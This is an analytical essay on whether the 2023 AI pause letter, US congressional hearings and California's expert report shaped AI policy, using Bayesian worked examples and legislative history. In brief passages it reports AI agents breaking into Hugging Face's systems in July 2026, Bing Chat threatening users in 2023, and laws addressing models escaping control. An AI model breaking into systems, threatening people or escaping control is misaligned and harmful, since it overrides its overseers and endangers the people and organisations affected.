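It was not entirely clear what would have counted as compliance. The letter called for a pause on systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described a pause on models "larger" than GPT-4. A developer that built a more powerful model without making it larger could have satisfied the second wording but violated the first.

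#### The response

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter on 13 April 2023 at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He said that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, and called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reported the remark, and Gizmodo quoted it more fully.

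In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee under oath that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, the same length of time as the pause that the pause letter's signatories wanted. But in September, MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) said that the pause had obviously not happened.

#### The rival causes

The question is whether the letter caused OpenAI's decision not to be training GPT-5 in mid-April 2023. It did only if OpenAI would have been training the model by then had there been no letter.

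OpenAI had other reasons to wait. It had released GPT-4 only the month before. Altman said OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out (The Decoder, 2023). He also told the MIT audience that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways (BigDATAwire, *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models*, 2023). At the May Senate hearing, he said OpenAI had spent "well over 6 months" on GPT-4 between the end of its training and its release (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*), so a long interval between models was already normal for OpenAI before the letter.

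However, The Decoder noted that Altman's remark conflicted with a February analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley. If OpenAI had been training GPT-5 in February and had stopped by April, the letter would be much more likely to be the cause. Chip records from those months could settle whether that happened.

#### The calculation

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability that the letter changed OpenAI's training plans. The chance that Altman would say OpenAI was not training GPT-5 is 90% if the letter changed those plans and 60% if it did not.

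(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

So the remark raises the probability from 20% to 27%. Even that small rise is misleading, which becomes clear when the other 80% is split into concrete rivals. Suppose there is a 50% probability that OpenAI had planned a long gap anyway, and a 30% probability that it was already training GPT-5 and took no notice of the letter. Altman's remark has a 0.9 chance under the planned gap and a 0.1 chance if OpenAI was secretly training, since he would then have had to lie. (Together these give the same 0.6 as before.)

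| Explanation | Before the remark | Chance of the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter changed OpenAI's plans | 20% | 0.9 | 27% |
| OpenAI had planned a gap anyway | 50% | 0.9 | 68% |
| OpenAI was training GPT-5 regardless | 30% | 0.1 | 5% |

Before Altman spoke, the planned gap in training was two and a half times as likely an explanation as the letter, and his remark didn't change that ratio. The remark is good evidence against secret training, but on these numbers it is not evidence about whether the company changed a plan to train or never had one.

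An internal memo naming the letter as the reason for the delay would be much stronger evidence that the letter mattered. Such a memo might well not exist even if the letter did matter, so its probability in that case is only 0.2. If the letter had made no difference, the memo would be a strange thing to write, so its probability is 0.01.

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.04 / 0.048 ≈ 83%

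Fairfield and Charman recommend expressing this difference in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The remark is then worth 1.8 decibels and the memo 13. One decibel is about the smallest difference that people can reliably judge, so the remark's effect is barely noticeable. If both were found, the likelihood ratios would multiply (1.5 × 20 = 30) and the probability would reach 88%, assuming that the remark made the memo neither more nor less likely.

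Altman's sworn statement in May adds little to what he said in April. The oath makes secret training even less plausible, because perjury is a serious risk. But he was repeating nearly the same claim, and he again did not credit the letter.

#### The verdict

We can be highly confident that the letter did not produce the pause its signatories wanted. They asked for a public pause by all the key actors, which would have required a general announcement, and none came.

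It also probably did not change OpenAI's training plans in the spring of 2023, though this conclusion deserves only moderate confidence. A planned gap in training explains the same facts and fits both OpenAI's earlier practice and the reasons Altman gave. Private records could still show otherwise.

The evidence is weaker for other developers. A company whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could keep training within the letter's terms until it was about to overtake GPT-4, so its behaviour in those months is weak evidence of whether the letter affected its decisions. The letter may also have changed how legislators or the public thought about AI, but that is a claim about other decisions.

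### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to choose a biased set of cases before collecting any evidence. Someone who starts with famous pauses and successful laws will find that deliberation usually preceded them, because those are the cases people remember. A list with no failures is a sign of this error. It is better to take every bill from one session, or every major release from one year, and then ask which of them deliberation affected. Comparing many cases this way requires separate methods, but even an investigator with one case should ask how it came to their attention.

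People also mistake sequence for cause. Tech Newsday's *No GPT-5 yet, Altman says* (2023) reported in June that OpenAI had not begun training GPT-5, and also described the open letter. The article gives Altman's explanation that a lot of work remained to be done first, but a hurried reader could still conclude that the letter had caused the delay. Such an argument relies on dates and leaves out who took the request seriously and what that person then did.

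A test can also miss decisions that people changed in anticipation of the deliberation. A company that expects a hostile hearing in June may drop a risky feature in May. Comparing its conduct before and after the hearing would show no effect, even though the prospect of the hearing caused the change. A cluster of changes between the announcement of a hearing and the hearing itself is a sign of anticipation, as is a lawyer's memo about a bill that has not yet passed. The record should begin when the decision-makers first heard that the deliberation was coming. Because anyone can explain away a disappointing result by saying that the change came earlier, this argument needs evidence that somebody expected the event and acted on that expectation.

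The reasons a company gives for a decision can overstate or understate the influence of deliberation. A company that is short of chips may say that it delayed a model for safety, because that sounds better. If safety was only the public reason, it will probably be missing from internal documents written before the announcement, and the company may have released a similar model with the same flaw when it had enough chips. Executives may also have reasons to deny that critics influenced them. Altman presumably did not want to encourage more open letters, so his calling this one "sort of silly" is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

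Finally, a delay is easy to mistake for a change of course. If a company releases the same model on the same terms three months late, deliberation may have changed the date, but it did not change what the company released. Showing that the date changed requires an earlier schedule for comparison. Without one, OpenAI's long interval after GPT-4 could look like a concession, although the company had also held GPT-4 itself for more than six months before releasing it. A real delay still counts as an effect, and the verdict should include its length. Full compliance with the 2023 letter would have been a deliberate six-month delay, and any lasting change would have had to come from the safety protocols that developers were supposed to write in the meantime.

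## Congressional hearings on AI, and what became of them

Committees of the US Congress heard 233 witnesses on AI in 2023 and 2025 alone. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law setting safety rules for frontier models, which was the main thing many witnesses had asked for. The hearings may still have influenced which proposals legislators wrote, and what those proposals contained when an incident or an election made them urgent.

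### What the counts show and miss

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, counts 5 witnesses at AI-related hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The sharp rise in 2023 came just after generative AI tools became popular in late 2022.

Congress also passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, more than the legislature of any other G20 country. One, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. But the United States still had no federal law overseeing AI models in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. State legislatures passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025 alone.

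These numbers depend heavily on what each source counts. *Hearings*, an online tracker of congressional meetings on AI, includes any meeting with AI in its title or its committee's name. It therefore lists a May 2026 House hearing on "court packing" at the Supreme Court, held by a subcommittee that also covers AI. Counts of state AI laws have the same problem. Stanford HAI counts 150 for 2025, while a technology trade group counted 131 out of 1,134 bills introduced, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

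The latest edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index counts witnesses and federal laws passed, but not hearings or federal bills introduced. The share of bills that become law would be a misleading measure, because sponsors reintroduce old bills and divide long ones. In the summer of 2026, two House members split one draft into 11 bills, which raised the number of bills by ten without adding a proposal. Stanford HAI also warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

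Congressional hearings on AI also cover subjects less likely to include catastrophic risk. Between 2017 and 2025, 113 witnesses spoke on general AI governance, the category most likely to include it, while others spoke on national security, finance, health or energy. Much federal AI policy also comes from outside Congress. Stanford HAI counts 58 AI-related federal regulations in 2025, and the Executive Office of the President issued 28 of them.

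### Who testifies, and how well they argue

Industry supplied 13% of witnesses at AI hearings in the 2017–2018 Congress and 37% in the current one. Over the same period, the government share fell from 35% to 10% and the university share from 26% to 15%. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although its "other" category, which includes charities and advocacy groups, is slightly larger at 38%. HAI suggests that companies appear more often because they now build most frontier models and so have more of the technical knowledge.

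For *Hearings on the Hill*, the political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You assembled records of more than 70,000 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. They argue that a committee's choice of witnesses depends on what it wants from the hearing, its relations with the executive branch, and how much staff and expertise it has. They also find that partisan considerations affect whom committees invite. Because a witness list partly reflects what the committee already intends to do, it is hard to treat testimony as an independent cause of what the committee does next.

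To score the quality of a debate, researchers often use the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and three colleagues published in 2003. A coder goes through a transcript and finds each speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what people should or should not do. The coder then scores the speech on several scales:

- whether the speaker could talk without interruption
- how fully the speaker justified the demand, from no reason at all up to at least two complete arguments
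- whether the justification appealed to the common good or to the interests of one group
- how much respect the speaker showed for other groups and for counterarguments
- whether the speaker offered a compromise

Steenbergen and colleagues designed the index for parliamentary debates, so it suits hearings less well. Committee members spend much of a hearing asking questions, and a question often contains no demand to score. The index also does not measure influence, since a senator can score highly by justifying a plan thoroughly and answering every objection politely without ever introducing a bill.

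### The six "Oversight of AI" hearings

Leach (2026) studied the best-known series of AI hearings in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, heard 15 hours of testimony across six hearings in 2023 and 2024. The hearings covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

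Leach first classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines, usually about three, and grouped them into themes. Throughout the coding, Leach wrote memos on what understandings of AI the participants shared.

The paper gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, where it counts ten of the 16 as industry representatives. Its appendix lists 21 names, so 16 is a mistake. The appendix classifies eight of the 21 only as technology industry. Including three people who also have a second classification, such as Bengio, brings the total to 11, and including two more described as formerly in the industry brings it to 13. The industry share is therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on the definition, so Leach's claim that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" is too strong.

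#### Three shared assumptions

Leach found three assumptions that industry witnesses often expressed and senators often shared. One was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but said that current systems could not. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor well known for his warnings about AI, estimated the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

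Participants also assumed that nobody could stop AI. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Finally, participants assumed that American companies had to stay ahead of foreign rivals, above all China, and that AI built by those companies would support American values.

Leach concludes that senators took up these ideas from industry, but in some of the quotations the senator spoke first. Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing, and Dally did so at the third. Senator Chris Coons raised the values of Chinese AI at the first hearing, while the executive Leach quotes warning against China's approach to regulation spoke at the fifth. A transcript cannot show whether the senators had learned these ideas from industry earlier or picked them up from newspapers or from each other.

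#### Blumenthal's remark about a pause

At the second hearing, Blumenthal brought up the experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Two of the three witnesses, Bengio and Russell, had signed the 2023 pause letter.

Leach treats the remark as a sign that belief in inevitability had ruled out slowing AI down, and argues that neither Blumenthal nor Altman was willing to consider regulation that would slow it. This reading is doubtful because Blumenthal was predicting how companies would behave without rules, which is closer to the race model than to a belief that technology cannot be controlled. The comparison to a gold rush with too few law enforcers also supports adding more of them. Both men publicly supported licensing that year, which would have allowed an agency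 to refuse a developer permission.

The study is good evidence of how participants talked and which objections they rarely raised. It is weaker evidence of how common each assumption was, because Leach worked alone and gives representative quotations instead of counts. It cannot show that the assumptions changed an outcome, which would require finding a senator who dropped or weakened a proposal and connecting the change to one of those assumptions.

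### Licences and a road map, 2023–2024

Altman made the most specific request of the series at the first hearing, on 16 May 2023. He asked for a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent audits.

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for legislation that included licensing by an independent body. Both had heard Altman propose licensing in his testimony. Others were also proposing licences at the time, so he may not have been the source, but the hearings probably did influence the framework.

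The 2023 Senate hearings on AI did not lead to a law. In May of that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed a framework in September that included licensing, but Congress never enacted it. Altman later changed his position. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing a model.

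Schumer's working group held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, where senators met executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates behind closed doors. There is no public transcript, so outsiders cannot assess the discussion or trace an argument from it into the group's road map of May 2024. Apart from recommending spending, the road map mostly asked existing committees to consider legislation, and it placed no duty on any developer. Democrats lost their Senate majority that November, and with it the power to schedule votes on the road map's recommendations.

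This episode has signs of symbolic use, since the aims were broad and nobody had to give anything up. It is also consistent with a sincere effort that ran out of time. If an early draft of the road map turned up with binding requirements that the senators later removed, it would help distinguish between these explanations.

### The 2025 vote on state laws

In 2025 Congress considered preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. A budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

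The margin overstates the Senate's unity. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the chamber, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and he was going to lose anyway. Governors and attorneys general had objected to losing their powers, and their objections could explain many of the votes even if hearings on AI risk had no influence.

The administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order of December 2025, a legislative framework of March 2026 and a policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission that July. None of these is a statute, and EPIC contends that no president or agency can override state law.

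### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The most developed House proposal began as a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a graduate degree in AI, released it with the Democrat Lori Trahan on 4 June 2026. It covered research funding, cybersecurity, teacher training, workforce programmes and safety rules for the largest models. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

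The preemption clause attracted the most opposition, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The clause would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, but not from regulating how people use them.

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors divided it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. Saxena reports in one place that all 11 cleared the House Science Committee in July, and in another that only the bills assigned to that committee did. The second account is more plausible, because the bills were meant for several committees. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

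The safety rules went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it that day as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those developers would have to:

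- publish information about their models
- write plans for managing severe risks
- report safety incidents
- submit to review by independent organisations

A new under secretary of commerce would license the reviewing organisations, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Under Altman's 2023 proposal, the developers themselves would have needed licences. The FRONTIER Act would let a company train a model without permission, but the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its work in an emergency. The test for such an order is "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

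Independent audits appeared both in Altman's 2023 testimony and in this bill three years later. The hearing may have helped spread the idea, but it deserves little of the credit, because by 2026 states had begun to legislate on audits and developers had discussed them for years.

#### What happened in November and December 2026

Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. As of 4 December, neither had been reported. Instead, Trahan published an outline of a different version on 19 November.

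Congress did act on other AI-related questions. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits for large construction projects. The bill would also protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres. Crowell & Moring note that senators still had to consider amendments before a final vote. In early December, members of both chambers questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, mainly about chips and a suspected Chinese agent.

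### Why the bills stalled

Committee jurisdiction clearly caused delay. It forced Obernolte and Trahan to divide their draft, and it makes reform difficult. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select committee on AI, which would take subjects away from their committees. But jurisdiction does not explain why the bills that cleared the Science Committee then waited for a floor vote, because by then the House leadership controlled what happened to them.

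In the autumn of 2026, the House had only the week of 14 September before it left for the election campaign. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, joined 106 colleagues in asking Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had said days earlier that Congress could not rush AI legislation. He set the schedule, so the lack of time was partly his choice. The short calendar also does not explain the three years before that September, and the Senate found time for the permitting bill in the week after the election.

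Lobbying and campaign money are harder to assess. A Wall Street Journal article republished in the Hindustan Times reports that AI companies publicly welcomed oversight but sometimes privately warned against rules they considered too burdensome. Industry groups spent tens of millions of dollars on the elections, but they mostly backed candidates in one-sided races and sometimes cancelled each other out. In Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, campaigners accuse the industry-backed group Leading the Future of spending millions to derail regulation.

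This shows that companies tried to influence Congress, but not that they stopped a particular bill. Industry also lost the 2025 vote. Part of the industry wants a federal law because it would prefer one national standard to 50 sets of state rules. The stall left the state laws in place, which those companies were trying to avoid.

The evidence is strongest for preemption. The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November outline would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does (floor preemption), which would remove much of what companies would gain from the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

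People who want more oversight of AI also disagree about federal preemption of state AI laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December between Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, and Alan Butler, who directs a privacy organisation. All three agreed that AI needs more oversight. Fiefia thought three years of preemption was far too long for such a fast-moving technology. Schruers wanted consistent rules, partly because small companies struggle to comply with many different ones. Butler would accept a national standard if Congress matched the strongest state protections.

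More hearings would not necessarily settle the disagreement over whether states or Congress should regulate AI, because a legislator can believe every warning about AI risk and still think that California will regulate it better than Congress.

Legislators also disagree about how much regulation is needed. Proposals in 2026 ranged from audits to a permanent ban on superintelligence. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A bill acceptable to Trump might have lost the support of many Democrats.

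The FRONTIER Act probably stalled because of a dispute over preemption and because House leaders were in no hurry to pass it (moderate confidence). There is less evidence for 2023 and 2024, and it does not show whether legislators disagreed too much to pass a law or gave it a low priority.

### The surge of bills in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. New proposals soon followed, and more came in September after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and issued a public warning. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) gives the dates of the incident and of Senator Mark Warner's bill. The other entries draw on WLRN, Crowell & Moring and Hindustan Times.

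| Proposal | Date | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Introduced 21 July | A testing framework for frontier models before deployment |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Introduced 23 July | Developers keep the technical ability to shut their systems down |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Announced 9 September | A federal agency writes standards for tracking and controlling AI agents |
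| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Introduced in September | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a federal safety agency exists |
| Klobuchar's bill, with Cruz's support | In preparation in September | Developers work with government experts to test models for catastrophic risks |

The order of events suggests that the incident caused the surge, but it did not supply the basic ideas for three of the bills. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Warner introduced his bill that same day, so he can hardly have written it in response to the admission. The FRONTIER Act followed two days later, but most of its content came from the June draft. Klobuchar was revising a bill from 2023. The incident may still have affected the timing of these three bills and the attention they received.

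By contrast, the Hugging Face incident probably affected the content of the Stop Rogue AI Act as well. The bill deals with AI agents in particular, and its sponsors cited the incident as an example of the problem they wanted to solve.

Earlier deliberation may therefore have mattered by giving legislators proposals that were ready when they wanted to act. Weiss described this slow kind of influence. It is difficult to prove here because nobody has shown that these sponsors took their ideas from hearings rather than from staff, companies or state laws.

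In September, Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that Coxon's warning was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. But Bengio and Russell had testified in 2023, and William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, testified at the last hearing in the series. If Silverman is right, their testimony reached few politicians outside the subcommittee.

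#### Hearings as a substitute for a bill

On 13 September Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). The same month, an AI program built by one of his staff produced a memo that recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill", according to Mesa's *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (2026). Another newspaper had uncovered the memo.

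The memo is very weak evidence that Jeffries privately planned to use hearings as a substitute for legislation. His office said that he did not know about the program and never used its material.

#### The midterm elections

Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Such polls do not show what voters wanted Congress to do about catastrophic risk, since someone worried about electricity bills would give the same answer as someone worried about superintelligence.

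Trahan's new outline of the FRONTIER Act, published 16 days after the vote, is the best evidence that the election changed a proposal. Besides protecting stronger state laws, the act would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Federal officials could also order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

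Trahan had accepted weaker terms in July, when she needed Republican support to move a bill through a Republican House. By November her party was about to take control. The election explains the timing and direction of the change better than any known hearing does. She may have preferred the stronger terms all along but been able to ask for them only after the election.

### Plans for the next Congress

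After the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, committee chairs will matter more than the number of new bills. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) expects Maria Cantwell to lead the Senate Commerce Committee. Cantwell has proposed that developers promptly report serious incidents, including any loss of control over an AI agent. Zoe Lofgren, who is expected to lead the House Science Committee, names AI as a priority but said in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* that political divisions might make legislation harder.

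Neither chamber had decided whether to create a special committee on AI. National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains that House Democrats will make such choices official in the rules they adopt in January. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December to Schumer, who had not taken a position on the idea.

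More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly after an AI system malfunctions. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator, will join the House and wants federal safety standards with fines for violations. Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every ten years. But Democrats alone cannot override a veto of any of these plans.

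Democrats could therefore find it easier to investigate than to legislate. A House chair can usually issue a subpoena without Republican support, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists investigations that legislators have already promised. Several concern Nvidia's chip sales, government surveillance or Google's treatment of schools, so the number of technology hearings could rise sharply in 2027 without much more discussion of whether frontier models are safe.

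## State and European laws that came out of deliberation

While Congress was still debating, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union adopted binding rules for frontier developers. California's law is the easiest to trace because readers can compare the two bills State Senator Scott Wiener wrote a year apart and the expert report that came out between them.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

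Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the model down and reasonable measures against critical harm. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and required them to hire outside auditors. If a model caused death, injury or other serious damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's second bill, describes both bills in detail.

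OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047. Eight members of Congress from California also opposed it, telling Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August 2024 it wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised ones became just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted any rule to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

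Newsom probably objected more to how much SB 1047 required of companies than to its omission of small models and risky uses. If those omissions had been his main worry, he should have held out for a bill that covered them. Instead, a year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. He may, however, have worried less about false security with SB 53 because it mainly requires disclosure.

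### What Wiener took from the expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to advise him: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their group published a draft in March 2025, collected comments and issued the final version on 17 June.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill, but they did answer Newsom's demand for evidence. They argued that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. They also described what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

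By then, the state Senate had voted 37 to 0 to pass Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July, 22 days after the report came out, he added transparency duties for the largest developers. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the group's recommendations.

The wording of SB 53 supports him. One of the findings at the start of the bill, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), repeats the report's fourth principle word for word, and several others closely paraphrase the report. The table compares the duties.

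| Subject | SB 1047 | Report of June 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Reasonable measures against critical harm, and the ability to shut a model down | Developers disclose their safety practices | Large developers write, publish and follow a plan of their own design |
| Release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | More disclosure about testing before release | Large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
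| Outside checks | Mandatory audits | Third-party evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Large developers disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Whistleblowers | Employees can report violations to state officials | Clear protections | Protection for employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Incidents | Developers report to the attorney general | Developers must report, and users may | Developers must report, and members of the public may |
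| Thresholds | A new state board can change them | A way to update or replace them | A state department advises the legislature each year |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | No figure among its principles | $1 million per violation |

Shared wording shows that the drafters used the report, but they might have written most of the same duties without it, because SB 1047 already contained versions of them. The clearest additions are a way for the public to report incidents and a requirement that large developers send the state confidential summaries of risks from models they use internally. Bommasani and colleagues had argued for both.

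The report probably had more effect on whether a bill became law than on the bill's text. Newsom had rejected Wiener's first bill for lack of evidence, and a second veto would have meant rejecting a bill based on his own panel's advice. We can say with moderate confidence that the report changed a few clauses and made Newsom's signature more likely. A draft of the July amendments from before the report would weaken the claim about the clauses, and a record of Newsom's staff agreeing to the bill before June would weaken the claim about his signature.

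The committee that analysed SB 53 had held a hearing on frontier models on 27 May, three weeks before the final report. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, opened by noting that earlier attempts to regulate these models had failed. The hearing may have helped to prepare legislators, but no shared wording links it to the bill.

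### What SB 53 requires

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident involving a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits with no meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

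A large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing such risks. It must review the plan every year and, if it makes an important change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, and must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if a life is in danger.

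The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

### What the opponents removed

The July version was stricter than the final law. The Assembly Committee lists a dozen ways legislators then narrowed the bill, and says they did so to address "opposition concerns". They removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers.

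Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as three instruments for increasing transparency. The matching sentence in SB 53 mentions whistleblower protections and public information but omits third-party evaluations, such as audits.

Two trade groups opposed the bill outright, and three more, including TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it. Wiener negotiated with TechNet while Anthropic gave technical help, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Anthropic also endorsed the bill. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company praised the expert group's "trust but verify" approach and the choice of disclosure over technical requirements. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

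*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for excluding too many workers. The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on older, more general state law.

The law took its general design from the expert report, but lobbying by opponents weakened the parts that would have let outsiders check a company's claims.

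### Whether the evidence should come first

Newsom's demand for evidence is part of a wider dispute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his veto message as an example of a standard that can be self-defeating. If legislators wait for evidence before they require companies to disclose anything, they will keep waiting, because the companies hold the evidence.

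The argument starts from biases in what researchers know. Developers choose what to publish. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster produces no data until it happens. Many researchers also depend on industry for money or jobs.

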